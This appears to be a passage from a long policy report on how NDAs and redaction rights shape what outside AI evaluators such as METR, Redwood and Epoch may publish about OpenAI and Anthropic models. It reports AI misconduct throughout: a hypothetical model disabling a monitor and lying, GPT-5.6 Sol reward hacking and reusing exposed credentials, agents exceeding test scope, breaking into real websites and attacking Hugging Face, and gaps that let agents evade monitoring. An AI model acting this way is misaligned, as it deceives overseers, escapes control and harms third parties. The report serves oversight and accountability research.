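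The researcher's exceptions are more generous. Each piece of information stops being confidential two years after OpenAI discloses it, so something an engineer mentions in June stays confidential until a later date than something OpenAI sent in January. Trade secrets, however, stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Labelling something a trade secret doesn't make it one, but an evaluator who disagrees with OpenAI's label may have to risk a lawsuit to prove the point.

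Researchers can also publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. In the excerpts, suppliers need approval to publish regardless of which model they tested. Another exception covers information that a research group develops independently, but only if the people who develop it have had no access to OpenAI's confidential material. A two-person organisation in which both people read everything could hardly use this exception.

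Finally, researchers may disclose what a law or court order requires. They must try to limit what they disclose, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A court could therefore learn about a dangerous model without the public reading the evidence. The supplier excerpts contain no equivalent provision, though the missing parts of those contracts may well include one. A court can compel testimony in any case.

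### A deceptive checkpoint that OpenAI never releases

Suppose an evaluator receives an unreleased OpenAI checkpoint in January 2027. In its written reasoning, the model plans to switch off a monitoring program and tell the tester that the program crashed, and then it does both. In February an OpenAI engineer tells the evaluator which change in training probably caused this behavior. OpenAI abandons the checkpoint and releases a different model in the summer. The evaluator wants to publish because another company might make the same change.

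| Excerpt | At once | After two years | If OpenAI refuses approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's publication clause | Publication only with OpenAI's written approval | No change, because the checkpoint is still unreleased | No publication, and no other route in the clause |
| Supplier's confidentiality clause | Nothing about the finding, but the evaluator may describe methods it can show it already had | No change, because the excerpt contains no time limit | Silence, unless the finding becomes public without the evaluator's fault or arrives from someone free to share it |
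| Researcher's exceptions | Publication only with OpenAI's written approval | Publication of anything that is not a trade secret, without approval | Wait two years, or publish results from a public version |

The two-year limit helps the researcher in this example, but it may not free them to share everything. The engineer's explanation could well be a trade secret, since it might save a competitor an expensive mistake. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the mere fact of the deception has commercial value. The transcripts are an intermediate case because they might reveal how OpenAI trains its models to reason. In January 2029 the researcher could probably report that an unreleased model disabled a monitor and lied about it, but might have to leave out the engineer's explanation, which would help other companies avoid the problem.

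Two years is also a long time in this field. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on OpenAI models published in February, April, August and November 2025 and June 2026. A warning delayed by two years would concern a model several generations old, although a lesson about training might still be useful.

If OpenAI refuses approval, the most promising option is to look for the same behaviour in a released model. A researcher could publish that result without permission. A supplier would need approval for work done under the contract, but might run the test separately on an ordinary account. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI lets evaluators publish without approval when they test a released model independently. OpenAI might object that the evaluator used confidential information to decide what to test, since suppliers may use such information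 only for their services. The released model may also not show the behaviour, in which case the test would reveal nothing about the checkpoint.

If an employee told a newspaper about the deception, the story might count as public through no fault of the evaluator. But if the evaluator confirmed it, that would add the word of someone who saw the evidence. An evaluator with nothing in writing about such cases would be wise to stay quiet until a lawyer has read the contract.

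### What approval means in practice

A contract may give a developer more control than it uses. METR (2026) says that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under "a standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions about risk. It reported that it changed no conclusions or tone in response to the review, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

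METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The independence of the published conclusions therefore depended partly on OpenAI honouring an understanding that was not contractually binding. METR's acknowledgement was more candid than most conflict-of-interest disclosures.

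The NDA limited what readers could check even when nobody altered a conclusion. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI, such as that the company had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR summarised these assurances in a table and warned that it had not verified them. For its assumptions about how quickly OpenAI's models might improve, METR stated there only that OpenAI had shared relevant confidential information. Readers can see that METR found the assumptions reasonable, but not what information persuaded it.

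METR used a similar arrangement when it assessed several companies together. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access to their models and free use of them. Twelve of the fifteen evaluation reports on its list came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. A group that refused every NDA would have been unable to evaluate most of the models on METR's list before their release.

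In October 2026, during talks about evaluators working inside AI companies, OpenAI described a considerably narrower power than the supplier's publication clause gives it. It told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A statement to a news agency does not amend a contract, so an evaluator who prefers the newer position should ask for it in writing.

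### Other developers' terms

Reuters saw an evaluation contract that can bar a firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. It reported that AI companies already use such language in some contracts. The fullest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which recorded how eight of them deal with outside evaluators.

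| Developer | What evaluators may publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Independent tests of released models without approval; pre-release work only with approval |
| Google DeepMind | No publication right listed; company staff write up the results and do not name the testers |
| xAI | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
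| Z.ai | Their findings, without approval once the model is public |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No information |

Much of this comes from the companies' short answers to a survey. "Review and possible redaction" could mean that a developer may delete a few lines, or so much that nothing useful remains. It is also unclear whether a developer that offers review can refuse publication altogether. A blank for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba shows only that the Institute found nothing to record, since the company may have unpublished terms.

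Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the most permissive rule on paper. The only evaluator it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is subordinate to a government ministry, so what becomes public may not depend mainly on Z.ai's permission. The rule takes effect when a model is released, so it also would not help with the deceptive checkpoint. None of the terms in the index clearly lets an evaluator publish, without the developer's involvement, findings about a model that is never released.

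OpenAI describes outside tests in its system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models. It lets the evaluator check its summary for factual accuracy and publishes excerpts that both sides have agreed on, but keeps the final say over what appears. An evaluator may therefore approve every sentence about its work and still think that the most important one is missing. A separate report solves this problem only if the evaluator has the right to publish one.

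The Institute compared these practices with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to its summary of the relevant part, companies that sign the code must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and evaluators must follow strict confidentiality protocols. The summary includes no right for evaluators to publish, so a company could apparently satisfy these provisions with a thorough assessment that few outsiders ever read.

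Anthropic's terms changed after the index appeared. In October 2026 it was developing three levels of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Only evaluators with the narrowest access need approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions from the others, who may challenge those redactions publicly. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, began with the narrowest access and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. New evaluators, whose reputations are less established, therefore have the least freedom to disagree in public. Anthropic argues that they need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company.

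### Did OpenAI tighten its rules in August 2026?

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two evaluations in which its models had acted outside the intended boundaries, and promised to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks. The announcement concerned the safety of the tests, although the headline of The Cyber Express' report, *OpenAI Tightens AI Evaluation Safeguards After Testing Incidents*, could be read to mean that evaluators now face stricter secrecy.

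The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one of these evaluations. It gave models internet access so that they could download tools while attacking a simulated network, but did not explain what else they were allowed to do online. The Institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included reusing an access token that another company's model had left exposed and registering accounts with outside services. Irregular, a security firm, ran the other evaluation. It told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the system, so they did have access. A fictional target's name happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into the real site.

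OpenAI's review was to cover the scope of tests, requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation from outside systems, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. It was also to set clearer procedures for reporting incidents. The announcement did not change who may publish a finding or what counts as confidential, and neither did OpenAI's earlier guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In that guidance, OpenAI asked evaluators to report their methods, budgets and checks in detail, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

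The incidents show how a confidentiality agreement could conflict with the need to warn victims. If an evaluator discovers that a model has broken into a stranger's website, the evidence may be confidential work product, but the website's owner needs to know about it. OpenAI reported that affected third parties in the Irregular case received notice. An evaluator should not have to negotiate permission during an emergency, so a standing exception for warning victims would be a sensible part of any new notification procedure.

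### How METR keeps secrets

OpenAI's confidentiality clause bars suppliers from publishing confidential information and requires them to have procedures that minimise its unauthorised use or disclosure. METR's procedures are the most fully described example. In February 2026 METR published an outline of its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. The policy covers information about models, funding, policy work and relationships with developers. Staff start the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it. Employees can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

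Information about unreleased models gets the strictest treatment. When a developer grants access, METR gives the model a random-sounding animal name, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on that evaluation can generate or read the model's answers. They also work in a secret copy of METR's testing and analysis code that other colleagues can't open.

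A restricted copy of the code is useful because ordinary changes to shared code might reveal that a new model accepts longer documents, or that an evaluation is due next week. Codenames help prevent similar accidental leaks in conversation. Someone who overhears that "playful-panda" did badly learns much less than someone who hears the name of a company and its next product.

METR also trains new staff with mock questioning, because people can reveal secrets without stating them. Suppose a journalist asks an evaluator whether they have access to unreleased models from six companies. If the evaluator says no for five and declines to comment on the sixth, the journalist can infer that they have access to the sixth company's model. METR therefore warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something. It also warns them about meeting titles that appear on screens outside conference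 rooms, and about forecasting on public prediction markets when they might have inside knowledge. Staff log their mistakes and near-misses and examine what went wrong.

In March 2026, attackers got into a server that a METR researcher had set up for AI agents. A flaw had silently disabled the server's login page. The attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which the models' developer had given METR for free. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials, and METR (2026) found no sign that the attackers had obtained anything beyond the key. Separating sensitive work from everything else probably limited the damage, although it did not help METR notice the theft.

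In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it privately, and METR paid a reward. Attackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data. Keeping sensitive data separate works only if people store it in the right place, and a busy organisation will sometimes fail to do that.

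METR showed its account of these incidents to several of the companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response. This is understandable, since the data belonged partly to them. It also shows that a confidential relationship with developers can extend to what an outside group publishes about its own security, not just to what it publishes about their models.

#### The cost in criticism

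METR's outline does not discuss how its measures limit internal criticism, but they do limit it somewhat, because a colleague who can't read a model's answers can't object that the team has misunderstood them. This matters because evaluations involve a lot of judgement, and METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on it.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, above 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an enormous range of uncertainty, if it discarded them. METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement. Someone had to decide which attempts were cheating,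 and under METR's policy only the evaluation team could have read the attempts before the model's release. Until then, other colleagues could question the general method, but they could not point to specific attempts and argue that the team had misclassified them.

This problem is partly temporary. METR's security rules treat results from public models as less sensitive, so more colleagues can examine them after a release. But METR keeps hidden reasoning and versions without safeguards in a more restricted category even when the ordinary model is public. These materials often matter most in a dispute about whether a model is deceptive. A team could reduce the problem by giving access from the start to one sceptical colleague whose only role is to challenge the evaluation's conclusions. Each additional reader would slightly raise the risk of a leak, the same trade-off Conjecture faced with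 its short lists of people allowed to know a secret.

The policy also limits public criticism of developers. METR's staff may comment on specific points they can support with public information, such as a missing element in a company's safety framework. Outside official communications, the policy asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model with a certain ability. This is reasonable, because listeners would assume that a METR employee knows whether such a claim is true. But it means that some of the people best able to correct public errors about what AI systems can do have to keep quiet.

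Siloing teams helps an organisation protect its independent work. Under the researcher's exceptions in OpenAI's excerpts, a group can freely use what it develops independently if the people who develop it had no access to confidential material. Staff who are kept away from an unreleased model can therefore still work on similar questions. If everyone has access to the confidential material, the developer can plausibly claim that any later discovery came from it.

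### Epoch AI and the undisclosed sponsor of FrontierMath

Confidentiality agreements can also hide facts about the evaluator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced a mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than sixty mathematicians had contributed problems, many at research level. Epoch kept the problems unpublished because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being good at mathematics.

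OpenAI had commissioned the test, owned its 300 core problems, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI had tested o3 on FrontierMath itself and claimed a score of about 25%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper, after four versions without one. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

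Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI had funded it. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, posted on LessWrong in January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the project reported that nobody had actively told the mathematicians about the funding, even after the December announcement. The contractor believed that some of the paper's named authors had also been unaware of it. Contributors had signed NDAs of their own and been told not to email the problems or put them in online editing tools. They accepted these inconveniences to keep the problems away from AI companies, although OpenAI already had most of them.

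Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from revealing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder and made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the agreement. Fortune (2025) reported the apology.

Epoch later revised this account, saying that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Besiroglu had already acknowledged that Epoch told some mathematicians this, without naming the company, and failed to tell others. The contract therefore explains why nobody heard the name OpenAI, but not why many contributors were not told about any industry sponsor. Epoch could have told them that much in November, and a mathematician who disliked the idea could have asked questions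 or withdrawn.

Contributors objected for different reasons, and some were concerned about the reliability of o3's score. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. At that point Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, although Besiroglu's first reply had described such a set as though it already existed.

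Others worried that OpenAI could use the problems to build better models without training on them. A developer that can run a difficult test whenever it likes can compare many experimental models and keep the methods that score best. People who contributed because they wanted a warning of dangerous capabilities might feel they had helped bring those capabilities closer. One participant in the discussion doubted that the effect was large and thought the test's public value outweighed it, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to keep quiet.

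Epoch's contract required it to conceal its sponsor, but OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Several people in the discussion told Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that this would not reassure them much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. A written promise would at least have given Epoch a clearer legal claim if a whistleblower later revealed a violation.

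Epoch was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, so the agreement did not let OpenAI suppress a bad score, but it did keep readers from getting the information they needed to judge a good one. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It can keep that promise only if it refuses to sign another agreement like the one it had with OpenAI.

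## How developers review and redact outside findings

When an outside group tests a model under an NDA, the developer normally reads the findings before the public does. The group drafts a private report, the developer corrects errors and says what it wants kept secret, and the two sides settle on a public text. People use the word "review" for anything the developer may do to that text, which varies a good deal between agreements.

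Suppose an evaluator writes that an unreleased model switched off its monitor in 12 of 40 test runs. A developer with a right to redact can remove the two numbers as confidential, which usually leaves a gap that readers can see. A developer with editorial control can rewrite the sentence to say that the model occasionally interfered with monitoring, which leaves no gap. A developer with a veto can block the whole document.

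A veto is the most drastic of these powers, but editorial control is harder to detect because readers can't compare a softened sentence with the original. The powers also overlap. If almost everything in a document comes from inside the company, a right to remove non-public information lets the company remove almost everything.

### How one criticism reached the public

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

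METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a mistake in how Anthropic presented its survey results. Five employees had at first given answers other than "unlikely", the option for a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which means Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

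METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In one, METR assessed Anthropic's report as it stood. In the other, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result, so it moved its objection to an appendix. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended that people read the original.

Anthropic reviewed both versions before publication because the two organisations had a mutual NDA. According to METR, the review was mainly meant to let Anthropic remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic removed nothing. It also had a general veto over publication, which METR said was because the review process was still a pilot. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact information but not veto publication.

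The original's summary states outright that Anthropic had first overstated its evidence. The updated version's summary mentions this only in a footnote, though its appendix still explains it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on outside evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

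Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to suppress criticism in this case. This is weaker evidence of how it would treat a review that found a high risk, because here both sides agreed on the conclusion. Anthropic did weaken the veto somewhat in practice by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, since people would have asked why if the review had never appeared.

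### Checking the redactions in Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic also removes text from its risk reports before publishing them. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 gives two grounds for removing text: it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify this. Anthropic shows the removed text to an internal team that tests its safety arguments, to its technical employees more broadly and to some outsiders. It asks internal and external reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

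METR first assessed Anthropic's redactions in a pilot covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing text was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

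Anthropic removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how successive models differ and how its internal research was going. METR compared the full and redacted texts and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every deletion where it occurred. METR considered the balance reasonable because the details would plausibly have helped competitors, and the public would have learned little about safety from them.

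The important redactions concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than the earlier Sonnet 3.7, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed this information to judge whether the models were still too weak to be dangerous, and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which measures computing power after allowing for better training methods, but did not include the estimate itself.

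METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that the safety argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. The questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about training methods that could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. METR later acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

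In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic had removed five passages, four for "intellectual property protection" and one for "public safety reasons". METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought that some information in one passage could have been made public with little downside for Anthropic. These complaints are small, but readers can learn more from them than from a general assurance that the redactions were fine.

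METR found more important information in its private correspondence with Anthropic. It had recorded a significant objection about an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR reduced this to a minor objection after Anthropic explained that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had given those a basic check by hand. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

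None of this counted as a redaction, because Anthropic never put it in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it, although METR told readers about both problems in its own review. The February report on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that the public could not see. A company can therefore eliminate redactions without disclosing any more evidence.

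METR (2026) published two versions of the March review, as it later did in May. In the 2025 pilot, METR reported that an earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the totals don't show exactly which issues Anthropic had fixed or explained. Readers can compare the objections directly when they have both full versions.

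METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and of the section on automated research on 5 November. That made five reviews in just over a year. Publishing reviews regularly gives the public some protection against a developer's veto, because people will notice if one is missing. But each review covers only the part METR examined. In May, for instance, METR did not review Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

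### Four companies in one public report

Anthropic made the argument in its own risk reports, and METR criticised it. METR had more control over the argument in the Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026), which it wrote itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop them.

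After METR wrote its private reports, each company chose which of its non-public information could appear in the public report, but none had a right to approve the final text. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits to correct errors or add information they supplied. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

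The public report concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them highly resistant to shutdown. The four companies presumably disliked this conclusion, and any one of them might have blocked its publication if the agreement had given each company a veto.

The companies had considerable influence over the evidence. Each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. Each could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for publication. METR offered this option to withdraw partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies.

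METR was unusually frank about how those relationships affected its decisions. It had a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. A careful author might drop a weak, marginal claim anyway, but avoiding comparisons harms the public more, because a customer or legislator may well want to know which company has the worst safeguards.

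One reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary process, since a company that dislikes a report can decline the next evaluation.

### Two projects at OpenAI with different terms

METR and Redwood Research worked on two projects at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, they tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. The projects overlapped, but their publication terms differed considerably.

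#### The monitoring exercise

Each group sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. They were accompanied on site by OpenAI employees and used company devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permitted access.

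OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the system.

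OpenAI had a good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private. A detailed account of gaps in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it, including, conceivably, an AI agent that read the account online. Coordinated disclosure allows such secrecy until the gaps are fixed. OpenAI said that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

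This reason is a much weaker justification for the ban on independently disclosing redactions. If OpenAI had removed three paragraphs about the system's design, the researchers could have said so without helping an attacker much. Without such a note, the public can't tell whether METR and Redwood kept the summary short or OpenAI cut it. In the same month, OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The monitoring exercise evidently had a stricter rule. METR and Redwood both said they expected greater transparency in future.

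A METR staff member had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year, spending three weeks testing parts of the company's monitoring and security systems. Some of the findings first appeared in the Frontier Risk Report, so a developer's private test results can later become public through a document with different terms.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them for two days, starting on the evening of 29 July. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August.

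The extra visits changed the findings. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, they pointed out what this selection might miss. OpenAI then ran a simpler search, meant to find every agent that had used the main message board during the attack, and provided the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. On the last visit, they discovered that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was part of an agent's name. Private drafts help catch mistakes like this, and a report published after the first two days would have contained some of them.

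The day before it agreed the scope of the investigation, METR published its view of what such investigations need to be thorough. The Decoder summarised these requirements, which are a useful standard for judging what followed.

| Access METR recommended | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
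| Read complete transcripts or examine the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution after an attack, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would behave under other conditions.

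OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing another attack. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, because many of the test's tasks were impossible, but it was also the one most likely to produce an explanation that did not reflect badly on the model.

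METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and they tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about each removal. For example, OpenAI had METR leave out some details of how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, and METR noted this in the text. METR's private report quoted over a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed METR to publish only thirty of them verbatim, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets.

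OpenAI commented on more than secrets and errors. In response, METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but stood by its substantive claims. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had reported making no changes of tone in response to OpenAI's review. A developer can influence a report without a contractual right to editorial control if the author wants to keep its goodwill. METR said its staff knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

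OpenAI called the result an independent investigation, and some readers objected that it was taking credit for independence after setting such restrictive terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, later criticised the short time on site and the researchers' reliance on AI to read the transcripts. METR had already disclosed both limitations. The researchers had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, and could not have read them all in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

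This is a more serious problem for independence than Mother Jones suggested. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of its AI assistants lying about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### What a redaction statement can tell a reader

The Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report both begin with a redaction statement. In the Hugging Face report, METR states that OpenAI removed no information important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers who will never see the removed passages rely heavily on this statement.

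| Publication | Could a developer stop it? | What a developer could remove | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research | Yes, Anthropic had a general veto | Sensitive information | METR could disclose removals, and reported none |
| Frontier Risk Report | Not the final report, but a company could leave earlier without explanation | Any non-public information about itself | A redaction statement, and notes on removals METR considered highly relevant |
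| Hugging Face investigation | METR reports no separate veto | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | A redaction statement, and notes in the text |
| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI | Reuters reports no separate veto | Sensitive information | METR and Redwood could not disclose removals independently |

The statement is useful because METR knows what it wrote before the developer cut anything. METR can also issue a "qualified" statement if it believes something important is missing, as a financial auditor can qualify an opinion on a company's accounts. If it issues an unqualified statement and someone later leaks a damaging passage that OpenAI removed, METR's reputation could therefore suffer. An evaluator that cannot disclose redactions has no comparable way to warn readers, so they can infer very little from the absence of a warning in the monitoring summary.

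METR's statement covers only what was important to its conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR decided which redactions were relevant enough to mention, and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. An anonymised detail that made no difference to METR's conclusion about the industry might have been very important to someone comparing the four companies.

Removing supporting evidence can also make a true conclusion less persuasive. METR reported that the companies had cut some interesting details that supported its main claims, but that these cuts did not lead to a qualified statement. Since one of those claims was that AI agents could plausibly start unauthorised operations, some of the missing details probably made the danger more vivid. A sceptical reader could reasonably find the published version less convincing than METR found the complete one.

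The limit on quotations in the Hugging Face report can similarly prevent readers from finding any mistakes METR made. A reader who suspects that METR misunderstood an agent's reasoning needs the agent's original words to check. A paraphrase is not enough, even if it is accurate and METR is right that the original wording would not change its conclusions.

A redaction statement also can't cover evidence that the developer never supplied. OpenAI assured METR that the Hugging Face transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. But METR had no direct access to the systems that stored them, so it could not search for other transcripts. The statement also doesn't cover events outside the agreed dates, so it could be accurate even if something important happened on 14 July.

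No statement in a published report can correct for companies that silently withdrew from the assessment. If ten companies joined and the two with the worst results left, the evaluator could truthfully say that no redaction affected its conclusions about the other eight, but anyone who treated those eight as typical of the industry would underestimate the danger. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI may have been the only companies that ever joined METR's pilot, but readers can't be sure because participants could withdraw silently.

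METR has warned the public not to infer too much from its silence. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's commitments, a METR representative said the group had written an earlier post to dispel the idea that it formally oversaw all the leading developers and would tell people if anything really concerning was happening. The representative also said METR could not promise to evaluate every leading company's models at short notice, but that the companies' reluctance to share access was the bigger obstacle. METR may therefore have published nothing about a model because it never had the chance to examine it.

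## Agreements for evaluators working inside the companies

After an attack in the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to its offices, where they spent six days. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more lasting arrangement called embedded assessment, in which outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices. Both companies had signed agreements by mid-November. Anthropic gave one evaluator access to most of its internal information, with a few listed exceptions, while OpenAI gave four organisations access to specified material for specified questions.

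### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should increase model capabilities more slowly, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training as well as in finished models.

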